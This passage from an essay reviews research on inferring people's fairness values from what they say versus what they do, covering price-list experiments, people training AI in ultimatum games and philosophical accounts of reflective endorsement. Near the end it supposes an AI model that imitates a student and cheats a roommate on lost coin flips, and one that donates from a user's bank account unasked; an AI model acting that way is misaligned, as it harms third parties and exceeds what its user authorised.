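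Values are also harder to infer when people are still learning how to get what they want. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study a predictor that watches someone improve with practice and tries to infer what that person was aiming for all along. They prove that some methods work when the person's choices improve in certain ways, and that no such guarantee is possible in other cases. So an observer need not count early mistakes against a person's values, but has to know something about how people improve. For example, four-year-olds who keep their stickers and eight-year-olds who share might differ in skill or in what they care about, and their choices alone don't show which.

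### What people's words add to their choices

Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which they infer from choices, from stated preferences, which people report. Many economists long distrusted stated preferences because people often don't do what they say they will. Méango, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Combining stated and revealed preferences*, suggest a way to use these reports even when they are inaccurate. Suppose an interviewer describes several jobs, and one job seeker reports a 90% chance of accepting each of them, while another says 90% for the well-paid jobs and 10% for the rest. Both may exaggerate, but the second cares more about pay. A researcher can therefore compare the actual choices of people who gave the same answers.

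The team applied the method to an American survey in which people under 65 estimated how likely they were to be working in two years if their health was good and if it was poor. Their answers implied that poor health raises the chance of being out of work by about 24 percentage points. Estimates based on what people later did were smaller, and combining the two sources gave results close to those smaller estimates. People seem to have overestimated how much their health would affect their work.

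The method could be adapted to moral choices by asking students whether they would accept the result if they lost a coin flip for $1, $10 or $100. If a student says yes only for $1, her answer is informative even if she would really cheat for $1 too. But the method assumes that people with different underlying traits answer differently, which isn't true if fair and vain students all say they would always accept the loss. Questions about fairness therefore need to include an answer that is less than perfectly fair but still respectable.

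Words and deeds can also disagree when nobody is pretending. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, asked 267 American adults to choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI model that would make similar choices for them. The participants had a reason to be candid, because the model's choices could determine their bonus. The model matched 74% of their later choices when given their earlier ones, and 71% when given their instructions. Giving the model two earlier choices was as useful as giving it the instructions.

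The main difficulty was writing the instructions. When an AI model wrote them instead, they predicted about as well as the choices did. Around half of the participants communicated better through choices, and a quarter did better through instructions, but participants did not pick the better method for themselves significantly more often than chance. If people struggle to describe their taste in lotteries, where they have no image to protect, then some of the gap between professed fairness and conduct probably also arises because people describe their values poorly. However, lotteries have no accepted moral answer, so the 3-point gap is weak evidence of how large the difference would be for fairness.

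The study also shows that AI systems already have to decide whether to follow words or deeds. When a participant's instructions and earlier choices pointed to different lotteries, Anthropic's Claude was more likely than OpenAI's GPT to follow the instructions.

Social media companies usually go by deeds, showing people more of what they click on. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied Americans aged 18 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with unreliable sources. Of the 38 people who otherwise qualified, 34 showed this gap, and the researchers interviewed 20 of them. When these participants built a feed for an imaginary person, they chose more reliable news and found the result more satisfying than a feed designed to maximize engagement.

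Asking people to choose for someone else reduces the temptation to click, and was also meant to reduce the wish to look good. But people may then choose what they think others ought to read, which may differ from what they want for themselves. The interviews can't separate these two preferences. With 20 participants, all chosen because their words and deeds disagreed, the interviews are better evidence of how people explain the disagreement than of how common it is.

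### How the method of asking changes the answer

Even when people make a real sacrifice, the results can depend on how a researcher offers the choice. *Eliciting Moral Preferences under Image Concerns* (Bénabou, Falk and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 697 participants in Bonn could take money for themselves or have the researchers donate €350 to treat tuberculosis patients in India, enough to save one life on average. Some made a single choice between €100 and the donation. Others made 21 choices, with the money rising from €0 to €200, and knew that the researchers would pick one at random to carry out.

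The researchers also varied the audience. In the low-image condition, not even the experimenter could connect a choice to a name. In the high-image condition, participants knew they would have to read their choice aloud to a committee of three, who would rate how prosocial it was. The table shows how many gave up €100 to save a life.

| | Low image | High image | Increase in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
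| Single choice | 59% | 63% | 0.16 |
| Price list | 48% | 72% | 1.01 |

The last column is calculated as in the coin-flip example. A learner using the single choice would conclude that the audience hardly mattered, while one using the list would find an effect more than six times as large.

Bénabou and colleagues had predicted this crossing. Suppose Alice cares a lot about saving a life and Bob cares less but wants to look like her. With a single choice at a moderate price, he only has to give up that amount. With a list, he has to match the highest amount she would turn down, and he won't do that if he cares only slightly about his image. But when image matters a great deal, the list makes the virtuous choice cheaper. Someone who turns down every amount up to €200 gives up only about €100 on average, because the draw could land on any line. And someone who turns down everything up to €150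 may get a draw above that, in which case she takes the money after promising to turn down smaller amounts.

The evidence for the full pattern is suggestive. The difference between the two methods had a p-value of 0.065 in the low-image condition and 0.070 in the high-image one, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The evidence that the audience affected the list more was stronger, significant at the 1% level. In a separate experiment with 366 people, the method made no significant difference to how many chose a university shop voucher over €10, which suggests that the moral nature of the choice matters.

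If the model is right, a learner should have people answer a price list in private. When image concerns are weak, people's answers on the list match what the cause is worth to them, whereas even slight vanity inflates a single choice. By that reasoning, the 48% is the best of the four estimates of how many people would give up €100 for the patients. It could still be too high if participants were trying to impress themselves. Forced choices between values can mislead in studies of machines too. *Mind the Gap* (2026) warns that they make language models' answers highly sensitive to framing.

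### When the learner is the audience

People may also behave differently because they know that something is learning from them. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, had 213 people respond to offers of $1 to $6 out of $10 in the ultimatum game, where rejecting an offer leaves both players with nothing. The researchers told about half of the participants that their decisions would train an AI system that they would face in a later session. This group rejected offers of $3 or less more often than the others did, but responded to fairer offers in about the same way.

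In a second experiment, people rejected more unfair offers even when only strangers would face the system they trained. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reported the same increase in rejections across five experiments. The increase persisted when participants returned and learned that their choices would no longer train anything, so the training seems to have formed a habit.

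These participants insisted on a fair share for themselves but did not show that they would give one to somebody else. Insisting also required little sacrifice in the 2023 experiment. The bonus was 5% of the earnings from one randomly chosen round, so turning down $3 could lose a participant at most 15 cents. People in the training group also saw a picture of a webcam throughout, as a reminder that the system was learning from them, and some may have felt watched.

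The researchers did not ask participants about their motives. In *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, from Washington University in St. Louis, Kool says that people may not have been thinking about future consequences, and that the situation may just have brought out their usual dislike of unfair offers. Three later experiments, reported in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), support this explanation. The system learned how to respond to proposals, some of which the participants would make. Participants could have earned more by accepting low offers, because this would have taught the system to accept low offers from them. They rejected unfair offers anyway, which looks more like intuition than strategy.

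When people know a learner is watching, they act more as they would in public, so *x* is no longer 0 in the coin-flip model. If they treat the learner as a pupil, their choices will partly show how they think one should act, and the learner will overestimate how fair they are when it isn't there. That makes the data worse for predicting behavior but perhaps better for finding out what people think is right. Observing people secretly would avoid the problem, but it would mean deceiving them, which seems inappropriate for a learner trying to understand fairness.

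### The case for recovering professed values

Some philosophers distinguish a person's values from whatever moves her to act. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that people have desires about their own desires. His example is an unwilling addict who wants a drug but also wants not to act on that desire, and who identifies with the second desire. David Lewis argued in 1989 that valuing something means desiring to desire it. He also held that something is a value if people would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, in particular after imagining it as fully as they can.

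If this is right, a learner has a reason to take professed values seriously even when people don't live up to them:

1. A person's values are what she would endorse on reflection.
2. When she states a moral standard, she is often more reflective than when she is tempted to break it.
3. So what she professes is often closer to her values than what she does.

One objection to the first premise is that a desire about one's desires can be as shallow as any other. A student may want to care about fairness only because her friends admire people who do. Lewis's ideal conditions help a little, because a wish that depends on her not thinking about its source might disappear once she did. But the learner can't observe what someone would want after perfect reflection and has to guess.

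In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck believes that he ought to turn in Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but can't bring himself to do it. His deed is better than the standard he professes. A learner who always trusted people's stated principles over their conduct would send Jim back. Lewis could reply that Huck would give up the principle if he fully imagined what it meant for Jim, so the theory supports the deed. That reply works, but it also shows that what a person would endorse on reflection can differ from what they currently say.

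A person may judge her conduct differently at different times, so we need to decide which judgment counts. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines reflective endorsement as how far a person, looking back later, would still support the course her life took. By this test, smoking conflicts with a smoker's values if she will later regret it. But the result depends on when she looks back, and the life she has led shapes how she judges it. Someone who has cheated for twenty years may have adjusted her standards so much that she doesn't regret cheating.

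*Strategic Attribute Learning* (2024) suggests a way to choose between a person's earlier and later preferences. The earlier ones seem to be the better guide to the person's welfare if temptation caused the change, and the later ones if the cause was illness or parenthood. This seems right, but a learner often can't tell which kind of change it has seen, and the person may describe a temptation as a change of circumstances.

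The second premise is weaker than it looks, because people also state their values in arguments, at job interviews and in front of friends. Even calm reflection may form new values rather than uncover existing ones. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) draws on research suggesting that people in unfamiliar situations often form their preferences by reflecting. If so, the same person could sincerely give different answers to two interviewers who encourage different reflections.

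Reflection does not necessarily lead people to agree. Kurschilgen (2023), in *Moral awareness polarizes people's fairness judgments*, predicts that thinking about what is right will make people less selfish but also more divided, since some think fairness means equality and others care more about efficiency. A learner that recovered everyone's considered values would still have to deal with the disagreement between them.

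### The case for discounting them

The opposing argument is that selfish people can claim to value fairness as easily as fair people can, so a learner who wants to tell them apart has to look at choices in which they would give something up. This is a strong argument about how much a person values fairness, but a weaker one about what she thinks fairness is, because even people who break a rule can describe it accurately.

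Inferring values from behavior also assumes that choices show what people care about, but they do so only roughly, because people also choose in ignorance, out of habit, under temptation and in front of observers. A learner that treated every private lapse as a preference would conclude that most smokers who want to quit are wrong about what they want. But calling every inconvenient choice an error would make professed values impossible to refute. The learner therefore needs evidence of error besides the gap between words and deeds, such as regret, an attempt to avoid the temptation, or a different choice once the person knows the facts.

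The most persuasive reason for discounting professed values concerns action. Suppose a woman says that everyone ought to give a tenth of their income to charity, but she gives 1%. An AI assistant with access to her bank account should not donate the other 9%, even if she meant what she said and would agree on reflection, because thinking that something is right is different from authorizing someone else to do it. This argument limits what a learner may do with her professed values, but it gives no reason to doubt that she holds them.

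### Predicting a person and learning what she thinks is right

Much of the disagreement disappears once the learner decides what it is trying to find out. To predict whether a student will accept her next lost coin flip, it should rely mostly on what she has done in similar circumstances. It should give more weight to what she says if it wants to know what she considers fair, provided she has little reason to say it for effect.

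| Evidence | For predicting her conduct | For learning what she thinks is right |
|---|---|---|
| What she does in private at similar stakes | The best guide | Weak by itself, since temptation may explain it |
| What she does in public | Good for other public situations | Shows partly what she thinks others approve of |
| What she says people ought to do | A modest guide | Good, especially if she applies it to herself and to strangers alike |
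| Whether she binds herself in advance | Good when she will have that option again | Good, because she gives up the chance to cheat |

The two aims call for different responses to the same error. In the invented example, a good predictor would give the student a 62% chance of accepting a private loss. But if an AI assistant had learned only to imitate her, and she asked it to flip a coin to divide chores with her roommate, it would cheat on 38% of the flips she lost. Most of the people who cheated in Defever's booth named an unselfish method when asked what was most moral. An assistant that had asked them would have learned a rule that was better for the roommate, though it predicted their own behavior less well.

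A learner can keep both estimates instead of combining them into one number. The first is that the student thinks an even chance is fair, with some uncertainty about how far she thinks the rule extends. The second is that she follows the rule about 62% of the time when she is alone and the prize is $1.
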